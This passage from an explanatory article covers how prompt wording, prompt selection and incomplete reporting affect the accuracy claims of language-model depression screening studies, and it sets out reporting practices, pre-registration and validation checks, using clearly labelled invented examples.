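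Agreement across rewordings is more informative because it varies the prompt. Across Lin's configurations, it had a correlation of 0.71 with AUC, and the median correlation within models was 0.67. In the newer interviews, the correlation was 0.67 across configurations and the median within models was 0.59. A model that has picked up real signs of depression will probably give the same labels when the wording changes. But so will a model that relies on how much someone talks, which may be one reason the correlation is well short of 1.

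Lin tested whether this agreement could choose a configuration without any questionnaire results. For each model, the rule picked the probability-weighted sum of symptom ratings that agreed most closely across the five wordings. In the newer interviews, its AUC beat the median of the model's summed configurations in 9 of 11 models, as Lin had predicted. But that median included cruder scores based on the most likely answer, which the rule could never pick. Fairer comparisons removed the advantage:

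| Compared with | Models in which the rule won | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the configurations the rule could pick | 8 of 11 | +0.035 |
| Median of those using digits | 6 of 11 | −0.005 |
| Questionnaire wording, digits, participant's speech | 5 of 11 | −0.004 |

Most of the gain came from avoiding letters, which a developer can do without running the rule. Low agreement across rewordings is a useful warning that a configuration may be invalid, but selecting for high agreement didn't lead to a better prompt than a sensible default chosen in advance.

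### Choosing a prompt for stability

Some recent methods make stability part of the search for a prompt. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts for reading medical records, and scored each candidate on

λ<sub>1</sub> × accuracy − λ<sub>2</sub> × flip rate

with both weights set to 0.5. In each round, the language model saw cases that the current prompt got wrong or labelled inconsistently, then proposed new candidates. Including the flip rate made labels more stable across tasks and models, sometimes at a modest cost in accuracy.

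This formula could favor the worse prompt in screening. Suppose 30% of people are positive on the questionnaire. A prompt that leads the model to label everyone negative is 70% accurate and has a flip rate of zero, so it scores 0.35. A prompt with 78% accuracy and a 10% flip rate scores 0.34. Replacing accuracy with balanced accuracy would fix this example, because the first prompt's score would fall to 0.25. A team could also require a minimum clinical sensitivity before comparing flip rates.

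A prompt can also rank first by chance. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using three models and five random sets of questions. Even with 200 questions per set, two sets produced the same best prompt at most 30% of the time. Clearly poor prompts were easy to identify, but the good ones scored too similarly to tell apart. DAIC-WOZ has only 189 interviews, so a claim to have found the best screening prompt on it deserves caution.

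Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound on accuracy, calculated as average accuracy minus the standard error across sets of questions. This gave higher accuracy on new questions than choosing the prompt with the highest average in 6 of 18 comparisons, lower accuracy in 4 and the same accuracy in 8. The largest gain was from 23% to 31%, for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics with 50 questions per set. The method penalises prompts whose accuracy varies between sets of questions, but it doesn't test whether labels stay the same when a prompt is reworded.

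*K2P* (2026) uses another kind of agreement, choosing the prompt whose answers best match those of a separate "teacher" model. In 23 of 24 sets of candidate prompts, the prompt that agreed most with the teacher on the test questions was also the most accurate. When the prompt was chosen using 80 separate questions, as it would be in practice, it was the most accurate in only 12 of the 24 sets. In screening, if the teacher scored everyone too high, this method would favour prompts that did the same.

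## What a study should report

A team that tries many prompts and publishes only the most accurate one will usually overstate how well that prompt works. Part of its lead over the others comes from the particular people in the test and disappears when the team screens new people. Suppose 20 prompts are equally accurate in the long run, and any two of them give different labels to 20% of people. On average, the best of the 20 would score about 8 percentage points above its true accuracy on 56 test interviews, and about 4 points above it on 189. Readers can't allow for this unless they know about the other 19 prompts.

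### Prompts chosen on the test set

In *Harnessing multimodal approaches for depression detection using large language models* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2024), for example, GPT-3.5 summarised each E-DAIC interview and answered 11 questions about it, and other models used the results to predict the PHQ-8 total. The team trained the final predictor on 163 interviews and describes the 56 test interviews as "untouched". But it also reports choosing its three summary prompts by their average error on the test set, and it doesn't state how many prompts it compared.

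The team tried each of the three prompts on the original transcripts and on versions from which GPT-3.5 had removed unanswered questions. The average error on the test set ranged from 4.22 to 5.00 points across the six combinations. The best combination also had the lowest error on a separate development set of 56 interviews, so the team would have picked the same one without using the test set. The bias comes from the earlier choice of these three prompts, and nobody can estimate it without the results for the rejected prompts.

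The abstract gives an error of 2.85 points, but that figure leaves out interviews with poor audio and comes from the development set, which the team also used to decide when to stop training one of its models. On the test set, the same method had an error of 3.86 for the 25 interviews that passed the audio check and 4.22 for all 56 test interviews.

Reviews can also repeat selective figures. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 studies and gives a sensitivity of 0.84 to 0.93 and a specificity of 0.80 to 0.96 for language models that screen for depression and anxiety. The two upper figures seem to come from different versions of GPT-3.5 in one study of diaries, though a reader could easily assume that one system achieved both. The version with extra training had a specificity of 0.955, while the version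 without it had a sensitivity of 0.929 and a balanced accuracy of 0.844, which implies a specificity of only about 0.76. The review also found that most studies gave no confidence intervals, and it calls for standardised reporting.

### How a choice of prompt can reverse a conclusion

Selection can also change the answer to a research question, such as whether women in a sample are more depressed than men. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Large Language Model Hacking*, using 37 text-labelling tasks from social science. A typical question was whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The team answered 2,361 such questions with human labels and then with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task.

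In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of attempts. Testing 18 models with five prompts gives 90 combinations, and if the tests were independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, at least one false positive would appear 99% of the time. The 94.4% therefore shows how easily a determined researcher could find a false result, but it is a poor guide to how a typical prompt performs. With only the seven best models, the first two figures fell to about 70% and 68%.

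The average risk is more relevant for an honest researcher who picks one combination. Baumann and colleagues estimate it at 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the real differences and reversed 4%. Errors were most common when results were close to the significance threshold.

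Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in these errors. This figure may understate the effect of prompts, because the analysis compared only prompts with and without examples, and detailed prompts with brief ones. It had no term for individual paraphrases, and it held labelling accuracy constant, although a better prompt may work by improving accuracy.

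A similar result holds for screening. In the DAIC-WOZ interviews, women's PHQ-8 totals were 0.20 standard deviations higher than men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lin found that 16% of the 880 configurations reversed the direction of the difference, and that 14% made a difference between the sexes look significant. A team that tried several configurations could therefore have published a difference in either direction, or no significant difference.

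### What the guidelines require

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is the main guideline for this kind of research. Its checklist has 19 items and 50 sub-items, and which ones apply depends on the type of study. The table covers the items most relevant to a screening prompt.

| Subject | Required | Not explicitly required |
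|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Details of how the model generated its text, including prompt engineering | The exact wording of every prompt |
| Prompt development | How the team designed and selected its prompts, and on which data | The number of prompts tried, and the results for each |
| Model and settings | Name, version, last training date, and settings such as temperature | Numerical precision and the software that ran the model |
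| Robustness | "Consistency of outputs", as part of prompt engineering | Flip rates between paraphrases or between identical runs |
| Labels | The model's original output, the processed output and how the team set thresholds | How the team counted refusals |

Some of the checklist's gaps are surprising. A separate item on output quality, which also mentions consistency, applies to tasks such as summarising and answering questions at length, but not to classification tasks such as assigning screening labels. The items on protocols and registration apply only to evaluations in healthcare settings, so a study of DAIC-WOZ recordings could skip them. Publishing the code would usually reveal the prompts, but the checklist requires only a statement about whether the code is available.

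Gallifant and colleagues intend the checklist as a minimum standard for reporting and don't prescribe how to evaluate a model. They plan to revise it regularly, so later versions may fill some of these gaps. Other guidelines have followed. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) is an international consensus guideline for medical research in general. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues) covers only studies of medical summaries.

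Many studies do not fully report their model, prompts or settings. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, found no study that described its model in enough detail to repeat the experiment. None of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* printed its prompts in full, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. Prompts were better reported in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, where 23 of 31 studies gave enough detail to reproduce them, but only three fully reported settings such as temperature.

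### A reporting list with an invented example

The table lists what a screening study should report about its methods, with entries from an invented study of 120 test interviews.

| What to report | Invented entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Four full prompts, including the system message, in an appendix | One added sentence can change labels |
| Model, precision and software | Model X, version of 10 June 2026, used through the company's servers on 1–3 September; precision not disclosed | Models with the same name can give different labels |
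| Temperature and repeats | Temperature 0; prompt A run five times, the others once | Without repeats, chance variation can look like an effect of wording |
| Transcript version | Automatic transcripts of the participant's speech only | Adding the interviewer or changing the transcription can change labels |
| Parsing rule | Accept only "yes" or "no", ignoring capitals and full stops | A loose rule can turn a refusal into a label |
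| Refusals and unusable replies | Counted as negative; results without them in an appendix | Leaving them out can raise sensitivity |
| Criterion and cut-off | PHQ-8 total of 10 or more, added up from the eight answers; 36 of 120 positive | The flags supplied with the data can contradict the totals |
| Choice of prompts | Nine drafts tried on 40 other interviews, with all results in an appendix; A chosen before the test; B, C and D written as paraphrases and checked by two clinicians | Readers can see whether the test data influenced the choice |

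Lin lists the numerical precision and software for each model, and identifies the exact weights by a revision code or a digital fingerprint of the file. A team that uses a hosted model often can't give these details, so it should at least report the dated version and the days it ran the model.

A study should report unusable outputs separately because they can change a result unnoticed. In Lin's first run, one small model produced no valid probabilities for any participant when it read only Ellie's lines, and the analysis code left that model out of the median without a warning. The median AUC was 0.61, which matched Lin's prediction that it would be above 0.60. After Lin regenerated the missing output, the median was 0.59 and the prediction failed.

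Transcript processing can also introduce errors. In six of Lin's transcripts, the software had replaced empty turns with the text "nan". Lin reported the median AUC with those six people (0.753) and without them (0.757), so readers can see that excluding them made little difference.

The results table of the same invented study has a row for every prompt:

| Prompt | Unusable replies | People flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Labels changed from A | Positive labels gained / lost |
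|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (primary) | 1 | 44 (37%) | 75% | 80% | 78% | – | – |
| B | 0 | 48 (40%) | 78% | 76% | 77% | 8% | 7 / 3 |
| C | 3 | 37 (31%) | 69% | 86% | 81% | 9% | 2 / 9 |
| D | 0 | 57 (48%) | 83% | 68% | 73% | 14% | 15 / 2 |

Two runs of prompt A disagree on 3% of people, so the changes in the table are larger than the usual variation between runs. A team that published only its most accurate prompt would publish C, which misses 11 of the 36 people who are positive on the questionnaire. D is the least accurate prompt but misses only six of them. A clinic that cares most about missed cases might well prefer D, but it could choose it only if the study reported all four prompts.

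The last column shows that prompt D mostly flags more people, while some of prompt B's changes cancel out in the total. The study should also report 95% intervals. For prompt A, the interval for sensitivity runs from 59% to 86%, so 120 interviews are too few to show which of these prompts has the highest sensitivity.

### Choosing a primary prompt in advance

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. For a screening study, the plan should give the exact text of one primary prompt and specify the model, the parsing rule, the cut-off and the main measure of accuracy. It should also list the paraphrases the team will run as secondary tests. The team then has to report the primary prompt's result even if a paraphrase does better. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every combination of model and prompt and reporting all the results, which makes it hard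 to select the most favourable one afterwards.

The team still needs to find a good prompt, and it can do that on separate data. *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias*, a protocol for a study of clinical trial reports, sets aside 25 trials for developing prompts. Team members work on prompts independently, then meet to choose one. The final test excludes those 25 trials. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* followed a similar procedure with only five trials, revising the prompt until average accuracy reached 85%. That figure would be a poor estimate of accuracy on new trials, but the team excluded the five trials from its final evaluation.

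E-DAIC comes with a development set of 56 interviews that a team could use this way. A team with too few interviews to set any aside can use nested cross-validation. The team divides the interviews into, say, five groups, chooses the best prompt on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has served as the test. The average test result shows how well the procedure for choosing a prompt works, though the chosen prompt may differ between rounds. Sadeghi and colleagues used nested cross-validation to tune their regression model, but not to choose their prompts.

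Lin's study shows how to handle problems that arise after registration. Lin listed every departure from the registered plan, including the flaw in how the code scored some direct totals, and left the registered code unchanged. Lin also labeled analyses added later as "exploratory". The study didn't register a primary prompt because it aimed to compare configurations rather than recommend one.

Registration offers less protection with interviews that researchers have used for years. A team that has already tried ten prompts on DAIC-WOZ can register the best one and present its result on the same 189 people as confirmation. The plan should state which results the team has already seen. If the registered prompt performs poorly, the team can report a better paraphrase as a finding to test on new interviews.

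### Lin's five checks

Lin proposes five checks before a model's ratings influence anyone's care. They go beyond reporting, since some require new data:

1. Run several defensible configurations and report how often their decisions disagree, and whether they disagree about how many people to flag or about which ones.
2. Choose a neutral configuration in advance, such as the questionnaire's own wording with digits as answers. Then reword the request and treat large changes as a warning.
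3. Set the cut-off using a few dozen local patients who have completed a validated questionnaire. Check whether it works in any new setting, and measure the disagreement that remains.
4. Test whether the ratings respond to something other than depression, such as PTSD or the clinician's own words.
5. Keep the whole system fixed, and test it again after any change of model, precision, software, transcription or wording.

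The fourth check is the hardest to do with the existing interviews, because their depression and PTSD scores are closely correlated. It requires interviews with people who have one condition without the other. The fifth check matters most when a clinic follows a patient over time. If the clinic updates its model between two appointments and the patient's score falls by 4 points, the clinic can't tell whether the patient has improved or the new model gives lower scores.

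### Two objections

If a clinic will use only one prompt, a study of the finished product can reasonably put that prompt's results first, though results from other prompts still have some relevance. If the team fixed the prompt before the test, its measured accuracy is a fair estimate for similar patients, even if other prompts did poorly.

A study should report how many prompts the team tried, because the accuracy estimate is too high if the team chose the best one on the test data. It should also report results from a few paraphrases. The deployed prompt is unlikely to stay the same for long, since companies retire models, and clinics translate instructions or add a rule after a complaint. The paraphrase results give an early idea of how much such edits could matter, though the clinic would still have to test the new version. Other teams will probably write their own prompts, and they shouldn't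 expect the published accuracy if it depends on one exact sentence.

The other objection is cost. Running six prompts instead of one takes six times as many model calls, but for interview transcripts the total is usually small. Suppose 100 transcripts average 4,000 tokens each, and the model charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Six prompts would cost about $5 for reading, plus about $12 if the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time. Five repeats of everything would bring the total to about $84. (These prices and lengths are invented.)

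A team can also save computing time by placing the transcript before the instruction. Lin's program processed each transcript once, then reused the result for every instruction. This allowed Lin to run all 880 configurations on a single workstation.

Clinicians have to check that the paraphrases are equivalent, and their time is likely to cost more than the computing. A small team could limit this cost by testing only three or four paraphrases. If it can afford only one prompt, it can still choose that prompt using separate data, publish the exact text and state that it hasn't measured prompt sensitivity.
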